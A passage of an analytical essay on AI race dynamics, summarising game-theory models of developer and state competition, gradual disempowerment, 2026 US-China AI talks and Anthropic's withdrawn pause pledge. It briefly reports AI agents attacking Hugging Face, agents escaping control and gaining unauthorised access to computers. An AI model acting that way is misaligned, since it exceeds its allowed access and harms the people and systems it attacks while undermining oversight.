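Governments have little influence over *m*, which depends mostly on the technology, but they can influence enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because the loser also values some of what the winner gives away. If developers valued those gifts as highly as their own profits and pledged half, the effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the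 risk would again drop from 67% to 42%. Real developers would probably value the gifts less, so the drop would be smaller.

The most questionable assumption is that any team can achieve complete safety if it is willing to be slow. This sets the risk without a race to zero, so all the danger in the model comes from the race. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this assumption because they think no amount of caution with present methods is enough.

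Suppose the AI has a baseline probability *b* of causing a disaster even if its builder takes every precaution. This reduces the value of winning and losing by the same proportion, so the teams choose the same level of safety as before. If the race alone would produce a risk *R*, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *R*). The table applies this formula to two teams with *e* = 1 and *m* = 4.

| Invented baseline risk | Total risk with the race | Percentage points added by the race |
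|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 23 |
| 30% | 46% | 16 |
| 90% | 92% | 2 |

The teams behave identically in all three rows. A higher baseline doesn't make them more careful, because they can't lower it and the game doesn't let them choose not to build the AI. So even a correct model of how rivals trade safety for speed isn't enough to work out how much of the danger comes from rivalry.

### When companies could slow down without being forced to

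In Armstrong and colleagues' game, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Real developers make decisions over years, watch one another and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They ask whether two companies that care only about profit could keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

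At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. While that company is above it, both companies face a hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet happened. The hazard continues during a pause until safety research catches up. A catastrophe ends both companies' profits forever, whichever of them caused it.

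A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, and two comparisons determine the outcome.

The first comparison is between both companies racing and both pacing at speed *g*. If both race, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because it gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's. If the hazard is lower than this, both would rather race, even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down.

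The second comparison applies to a company whose rival will race no matter what. The rival's progress hurts the company whether or not it races too, so racing raises its profit growth by the full (1 − *g*)α. The company would slow down alone only if the hazard were above this level.

With values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their illustrations (α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5), the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

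| Hazard | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Faster growth is worth the danger to both companies |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down, even if its rival races |

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. They get the same three regions.

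The middle region best fits what AI executives say about themselves, which is that they would slow down if the others did. In this region, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one example, a company slightly ahead considers pacing until its rival catches up and then racing again. This would be worth 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 for racing immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

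Fear stops the race only if the danger is high enough, and a danger too low to stop it can still be deadly. At a constant hazard of 0.1 per unit of time, well within the range where racing is the only equilibrium, the companies would have a 37% chance of surviving 10 units of time and a 5% chance of surviving 30. They race anyway because they value current profits more than later ones and count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the damage to everyone else.

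Safety research helps in this model by reducing what a company gives up when it holds back. If the safety threshold rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, a company loses little by staying below it, and the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But pacing also depends on when the companies start it. A leader slightly above the threshold will pause and let safety catch up, but a leader far above it will keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting. Companies that put off slowing down may therefore reach a point where none of them is willing to do it.

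Rivalry has a more complicated effect here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where enmity always adds to the risk. With a constant hazard, a larger β reduces the lower cutoff but doesn't change the upper one. The more a rival's progress hurts, the less two companies gain from racing together, so they give up less by slowing down together. However, each company is still just as tempted to cheat on a joint slowdown.

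Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Two states that cared only about their relative power would gain nothing if both advanced. In the model, this would mean that β equals α and the lower cutoff is zero. The states would always prefer to pace together, although each would still want to race if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh's proofs require α to be larger than β, so extending the model to this case is only a guess.

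### Why knowledge of a rival can help or hurt

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *m* | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

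The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns its rival is right behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. A team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, but it can't be more than completely safe, so its extra caution doesn't make up for the danger when teams are close. In the third row, the risk is highest when teams know only their own capability, because a weak team takes risks without realising that its rival may be weak too.

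Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider companies that keep their models internal for some time before release, so that each sees its rival's progress only after a lag *L*. A company that breaks the common pace and works at full speed can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices, where *g* is the fraction of full speed that safety research can keep up with. If *g* is one half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can respond by racing, but it can't undo the lead.

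The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the illustrative values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, that lag is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6 it is about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long. The units don't correspond to calendar time, but the ratio suggests that companies that are only moderately afraid need much better information about each other than companies that are more afraid. Pacing would fail below the lower cutoff however open the companies were, and it survives any lag above the upper cutoff.

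The two models disagree because their players learn different things and can respond differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, capability is due to luck and everyone chooses once, so players can use knowledge of capability only to judge how close the contest is. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, capability results from how fast a company chose to go, so the others can see whether it has kept to the common pace and punish it if it has not. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help sustain a slowdown.

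In practice, an inspector who confirms that a rival is keeping its promise also learns how close that rival is in the race. That knowledge does little harm if the promise is worth keeping, but it could set off the sprint that Armstrong and colleagues describe if the promise is about to break down.

### Does shared ruin deter states?

People who consider a moratorium on superintelligence hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this description. So do Katzke and Futerman (2024) in *The Manhattan Trap*. They see a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. They point out that if superintelligence would give its owner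 a decisive advantage, racing for it would also greatly raise the risks of war and loss of control. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two identical players. They find that cooperation can become stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of arriving first.

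*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two states that may be unequal. Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries no risk but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. The greater the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a head start or a burst of speed affects who wins.

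For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Only racing is stable if *C* is below | Only pausing is stable if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma, where a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In the first row, for example, two states that think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good could end up either both racing or both pausing. Fudenberg and Koh find much the same pattern for companies, although the two models have little mathematics in common.

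Unequal states can also end up in what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", where the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to be careful, while the follower sees cutting corners on safety as its only chance. With the assumptions of the first row and a leader that would win 88% of the time at equal speed, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. A follower's recklessness seems to depend on its hostility and strength too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

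David Tan, who works on finance, reaches a far gloomier result. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are close to deploying AGI. Let π be the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* its value, *I* the cost of building it, and *D* the damage from a catastrophe to each state. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
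- for the other state: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state does better by deploying than by coming second whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and is worth 100, building it costs 10, and a catastrophe does 500 in damage to each state. A state that deploys can expect to lose 30, while a state that lets its rival deploy can expect to lose 100, so each state deploys even though it would be better off if nobody did. If the damage doubles to 1,000, the expected losses become 130 and 200, and deploying is still better by 70. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values for which AGI is worth deploying only because the rival would otherwise deploy it. In this example the region starts at 12.5, and doubling the damage raises its upper end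 from 137.5 to 262.5, so greater danger widens the region without slowing the race.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to attack. Refraining from deploying AGI does not protect a state from an accident with a rival's AGI.

Tan reaches such a different conclusion because of an assumption about what happens if a state waits. Shared ruin cannot explain the difference, because a catastrophe also hits everyone in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues. In Tan's comparison, if a state waits, its rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous AGI, so waiting does not change the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' game, restraint reduces the risk. A state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely. If both pause, there is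 no risk.

Now suppose the rival is no longer certain to deploy. If the state waits, there is a 70% chance that the rival deploys and a 30% chance that nothing happens. With damage of 500, the state loses 70 on average by waiting and 30 by deploying, so it still deploys. But the damage no longer cancels out of the comparison, because waiting might prevent it. With damage of 2,000, the state loses 280 by waiting and 330 by deploying, so it waits. It prefers to wait once the damage exceeds about 1,167. A large enough potential catastrophe therefore deters a state as long as its restraint has some chance of preventing the catastrophe.

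The two models partly describe different moments. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while he studies a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. That assumption is most plausible in the last weeks before deployment, if each side believes the other is ready. Before then, a government has more reason to think its own conduct will influence its rival's. Tan accepts that inspections could calm the race while neither side is close to deploying AGI, but he expects a sprint once one of them is.

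Roussel and colleagues also make the convenient assumption that under a pause, one of the states still eventually builds superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk. If control is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares think, that option does not exist. Suppose instead that a state that pauses still runs a 10% risk if it wins, and that racing raises the risk to 15% and gives the same gain in speed as before. For equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable then rises from 1.6 to about 6. The less a pause reduces the danger, the less reason a state has to pause. A hard technical problem can therefore keep a race going as well as make it more dangerous.

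The deterrent also works only on governments that believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading, and they cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government institutes for testing AI. In one poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But their model requires governments to consider loss of control worse than losing the race, and most of this evidence is about scientists and the public. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

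Even sincere fear can speed up a race if each side trusts only itself. When Tan lets a state believe that its own AGI is safer than its rival's, the damage, *D*, no longer cancels out. It makes deploying first more attractive, by *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If a state puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 60%, damage of 500 adds 100 to the appeal of going first, and damage of 1,000 adds 200. Both states can believe that their own AGI is safer, though at most one can be right. The executives who told Harari that they could not slow down, but could trust the AI they were building, reasoned similarly.

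Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race by itself and might accelerate it. The reaction to the summer's incidents only partly fits this conclusion. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several competing American AI firms soon voiced support for Amodei's call for pacing, although such statements are easy to make. In their model, a warning shot could slow the race by persuading companies that the hazard is above one of the cutoffs. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

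These games mostly use numbers chosen for illustration, unlike a calibrated model by Gan, and they leave out the mistakes and panic that exercises with human players can capture. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that two parties competing on a four-year electoral cycle shape American policy, which can reward choices that harm the country in the long run. A government might understand that it is in a trust dilemma and still be unable to act on that understanding.

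### Losing control to systems that obey

In all these games, somebody could have prevented the disaster by being more careful. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition might also cause a gradual loss of control, without any disaster.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the reason is voting and consumer choice, and part is that these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can bargain, strike or refuse. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions can function without most people's cooperation, and people lose influence that they had without any law granting it.

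Competition makes it hard for companies to refuse to hand decisions to AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies run entirely by AI have 5% of a market, and that their sales grow 10% faster each year than those of companies run by people. After 30 years they would have 48% of the market, and after 50 years 86%. The companies that kept people in charge would lose market share even if no manager changed their mind and nobody decided that AI should run the economy.

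Armies and governments face the same pressure. A commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. Changes in one area can also weaken resistance in another. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, and wealthy AI-run companies can influence laws and public opinion.

Solving misalignment would not prevent this. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, competition could still force owners to keep asking for the same thing as their rivals. Fear is also less likely to stop them here than in the race models, because there is no single moment of danger. Each transfer of a decision is small and probably profitable, and by the time the total looks alarming, taking the decisions back may be very hard.

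One objection is that someone still controls obedient AI systems. If a few owners and officials keep that control, most people will have lost power to other people, which is an old kind of problem. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that owners face competitive pressure too, and that an owner who must approve what the AI recommends or go out of business has little control. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a stronger objection, because slow adoption would give voters and legislators time to require human control where it matters. Its strength depends on whether those voters still have influence by then, and so far the evidence on either side is mostly historical analogies.

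This scenario does not require great-power rivalry, because companies in a single country would be under the same pressure even if no other country had AI. A government could relieve that pressure by imposing the same rules on all of them, as it does with working hours or pollution. But rivalry between states gives it a reason not to impose them, because rules that protect its citizens' influence could also make its economy and army weaker than its rival's.

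## Are the United States and China racing to build superintelligence?

In the race models for states, two governments both want superintelligence and either could get it first. People disagree about whether the United States and China fit this description, partly because "AI race" can mean that both countries compete in AI, that both spend heavily on military AI, or that each is trying to reach superintelligence before the other. Almost nobody disputes that they compete. The third claim matters most for loss of control but has the least evidence behind it.

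### Competition in AI and in military AI

Both governments treat AI as a contest. Washington restricts exports of its most advanced chips and accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through "distillation", or training one model on another's answers. In June 2026 it also stopped foreign citizens from using two of Anthropic's models for several weeks, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington's chief negotiator with Beijing, describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

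The size of that lead depends on what one compares. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The lead in chips seems larger. Bessent, while defending American chip policy, put China "probably many years behind". But a country with worse chips can stay close in models by using more chips, renting better ones abroad or learning from a rival's models. McGuire's judgement is the more worrying of the two, because in Armstrong and colleagues' game a close contest is the dangerous kind.

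The evidence for a military race is weaker than the phrase "arms race" suggests. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) defines an arms race, following the political scientist Michael Wallace, as abnormally fast growth in two countries' military spending, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic causes. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Scharre concluded that this level of spending was nowhere near an arms race.

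His conclusion was sound for its time, but the test could easily miss a race in AI. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10%, AI spending would have to grow by $70 billion in one year, fourteen times what the Pentagon spent on AI research in 2020. If that research spending had doubled every year and the rest of the budget had stayed the same, the total budget's annual growth would not have exceeded 10% until the fifth year. The estimate is also six years old and covers only one of the two countries.

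Military budgets are a poor measure of efforts to build superintelligence. Scharre points out that private companies make most of the investment in AI, and that most of it has nothing to do with weapons. This counts against calling the competition an arms race. But a superintelligence that a company built for office work could be just as hard to control as one built for an army.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the military competition better, because each side's pursuit of speed makes the other feel less safe. For example, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

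### What the two governments say they want

The clearest official call for a race came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The following year, the Trump administration published an AI plan entitled *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has also said it seeks "global AI dominance".

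In September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, politicians responded by pointing to competition with China. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American, CBS News reported.

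These statements are good evidence that American leaders believe they are in a race, but they don't make clear what would count as winning. A country could "win AI" by selling the best products or fielding the best-equipped army, without building anything far more capable than humans.

In September 2026, Trump added to the confusion by adopting "super intelligence", or SI, as a new name for AI in general. The White House said that President Xi Jinping had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" and went on writing "artificial intelligence", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. When Trump now says that the United States leads the world in superintelligence, he is talking about AI that already exists, so such remarks are not evidence of a race to superintelligence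 in the stronger sense.

Some people in American companies do mean "superintelligence" in the stronger sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Companies' ambitions can produce a race even if no government has chosen one.

Bessent also said in September that AI laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), a Hong Kong report. That is hard to reconcile with a national race. He was talking about liability, saying that OpenAI's management, and not a group of agents, was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the remark may not reflect a view on strategy. Still, an official who thought that any delay would give China a decisive advantage would be unlikely to say it.

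China's leaders talk about the danger more openly than Trump does. In June 2026 Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said that countries must work together to keep it under human control. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

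Public statements are limited evidence either way. A government secretly planning to build superintelligence first would have good reason to talk about cooperation. Xi's warnings also do not commit China to any particular action.

Beijing nevertheless rejects calls to slow down, which it suspects serve American dominance. That suspicion has some basis, because if both countries slowed by the same amount, the one behind would stay behind. Washington also rejects a slowdown. Leia Wang told CBS News that American officials think AI is risky, but that their main concern about China is technological competition. A government can therefore fear loss of control and still refuse to slow down.

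Some specialists propose ways to reduce the danger without a joint slowdown. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggests sharing good practice in cybersecurity, cooperating against misuse by terrorists, and starting technical talks between lower-level officials. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. His proposal requires less trust than a treaty, but it covers only the precautions a state would take alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a player slows down alone only if the danger is very high.

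### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A second 2026 paper, which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology companies and their leaders as "power brokers" in the supposed race.

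Rendall and colleagues use both works to argue that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They write that some people who spread the story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta would benefit if such a policy meant lighter regulation.

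Industry leaders disagree, though. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it was essential that American and Chinese researchers talk to each other. He blamed the lack of contact on America's view of China as an adversary. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so his position served his company's interests, just as Zuckerberg's served Meta's.

AI companies might exaggerate the Chinese threat and still understand Chinese AI better than most outsiders. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest against confident claims about Beijing's intentions, because the people who make them can cite little evidence from Beijing itself. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking China would stay behind if it had the chance to lead.

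### What chip policy reveals

Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on these chips, and it allows Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip under licence. A government that expected superintelligence to arrive soon and decide the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it. Rendall and colleagues infer that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

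In November 2026, however, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. Chinese companies had got around the controls by renting computing power in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, China. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

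That same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That delay would fit a plan to stay one generation ahead and profit from older chips, but it would also fit a race that Trump expected to end within three years. The H200 sales are better evidence against a sprint because they are happening now.

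The shifts in policy partly reflect disagreement inside the administration. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although it was formally the Commerce Department's. Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was too slow to restrict some Nvidia exports. A foreign government that tries to infer American strategy from chip policy might be seeing the results of a dispute between departments.

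China's behaviour is also ambiguous. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips. A country racing to build superintelligence would probably buy every good chip it could get, so the small orders suggest a longer contest in which independence from American suppliers matters more than speed. But Chinese companies were also renting advanced American chips abroad, so they clearly wanted the computing power. They may prefer not to rely on a supplier that Washington can cut off at any time.

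### The dialogue of 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm this. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks. Bessent said he hoped to work towards a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups.

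The governments published matching commitments at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both texts. Both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

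Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Warnings could also come too late, because a government that relies on company reports cannot warn the other until a company has reported the incident. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm eight days after its agents began attacking Hugging Face.

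On 10 November Bessent described more ambitious plans. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and World Journal notes that he did not commit to limiting development.

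The meeting in Shenzhen nine days later produced warmer words but few details:

- Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes.
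- Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. As VOA points out, no written statement from the talks mentions this.

During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" the technology.

The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported on 21 November that the governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are also due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

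The two countries could hold these talks and still race. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. The agenda so far covers accidents, misuse and testing, and each country can still develop AI as fast as it likes. McGuire said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He also thought talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. That would matter a great deal if the main problem is that each misjudges the other.

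### How belief in a race can create one

Rendall and colleagues warn that China might feel compelled to race if the story that it is already racing takes hold. The trust dilemma described earlier explains how this could happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 8 | 4 |

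Suppose the state believes its rival will race with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. Racing is the better choice when *p* is above one third.

Now suppose that China is such a state and sees a 20% chance that the United States is racing, so it holds back. Washington then announces a large national AI programme. China thinks a racing government would be 90% likely to do this, and a government that only wanted to please voters and companies 30% likely. By Bayes' rule, its estimate rises to 43%:

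(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

China therefore starts to race. American officials see China speeding up and conclude that they were right all along, although their own announcement caused the change. If the United States has the same preferences, it now races too. Neither government has lied or acted irrationally, and neither wanted a race.

A false belief that a race is under way can also do damage before the rival responds. Scharre worries that armed forces that think they are in a race will field AI systems without testing them properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. That pressure came partly from a funding deadline and not from a foreign rival,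 but a belief in a race could create the same pressure even if the rival was doing nothing.

Once both sides have reacted, the race is real even if the belief that began it was false. It is therefore easier to look for particular behaviour than to ask whether the "race narrative" is true:

| What to look for | If a state is racing to superintelligence | If it is competing in AI more generally |
|---|---|---|
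| Use of money and chips | Concentrated on the most capable systems, even at a loss | Spread across products, industry and the armed forces |
| Secrecy | Secret research and tight control of staff and models | Published research and widely sold models |
| Trade in chips | Buys all it can and sells its rival none | Weighs security against profit and self-reliance |
| Timing | Speeds up when its rival does | Follows domestic demand and budgets |

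No single sign would settle whether the two countries are racing. A company might keep its research secret to protect its profits, for example, and a government might increase spending after a rival's success because it had learned that the technology worked. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see anything like the secrecy controls of the nuclear arms race. Chip sales are evidence against an all-out race, although weaker evidence since the November rule. The evidence on the other two signs is poorer, because companies do most of the spending and have their own reasons to hurry.

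These signs could show that a state is racing, but not whether it races out of fear or because it wants to dominate. To find that out, one would have to see how it reacts to good evidence that its rival is holding back. A state racing only for fear of being left behind should slow down, while one that wants dominance should see a chance to pull ahead. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet given the other such evidence. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be a small start, but it would reveal only how each country checks its models, not how fast it is building them.

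## Has competition led developers to weaken their safeguards?

Several leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what safeguards each ability requires. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Companies usually date and explain their changes, so the frameworks are a fuller record of how rivalry affects safety decisions than the public statements of the US and Chinese governments. However, the frameworks record promises, and a company can do more or less than it promised.

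### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy divided AI capabilities into levels and tied safeguards to each. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was a little softer, saying that the levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to temporarily stop training more powerful models.

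On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits this rule. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the argument at greater length. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

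So Anthropic gave up the pledge partly because of what it expected its competitors to do. In a trust dilemma, such an expectation is enough to keep a race going. But nobody has tested this prediction, and a company that would lose money by pausing has an interest in believing it.

The passage refers to "other frontier AI developers" without naming a country, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. If "a few" means three, a six-week pause would use up nearly half of a lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23% of a lead over a Chinese one. A developer worried only about China could therefore pause much longer than one worried about losing customers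 to OpenAI.

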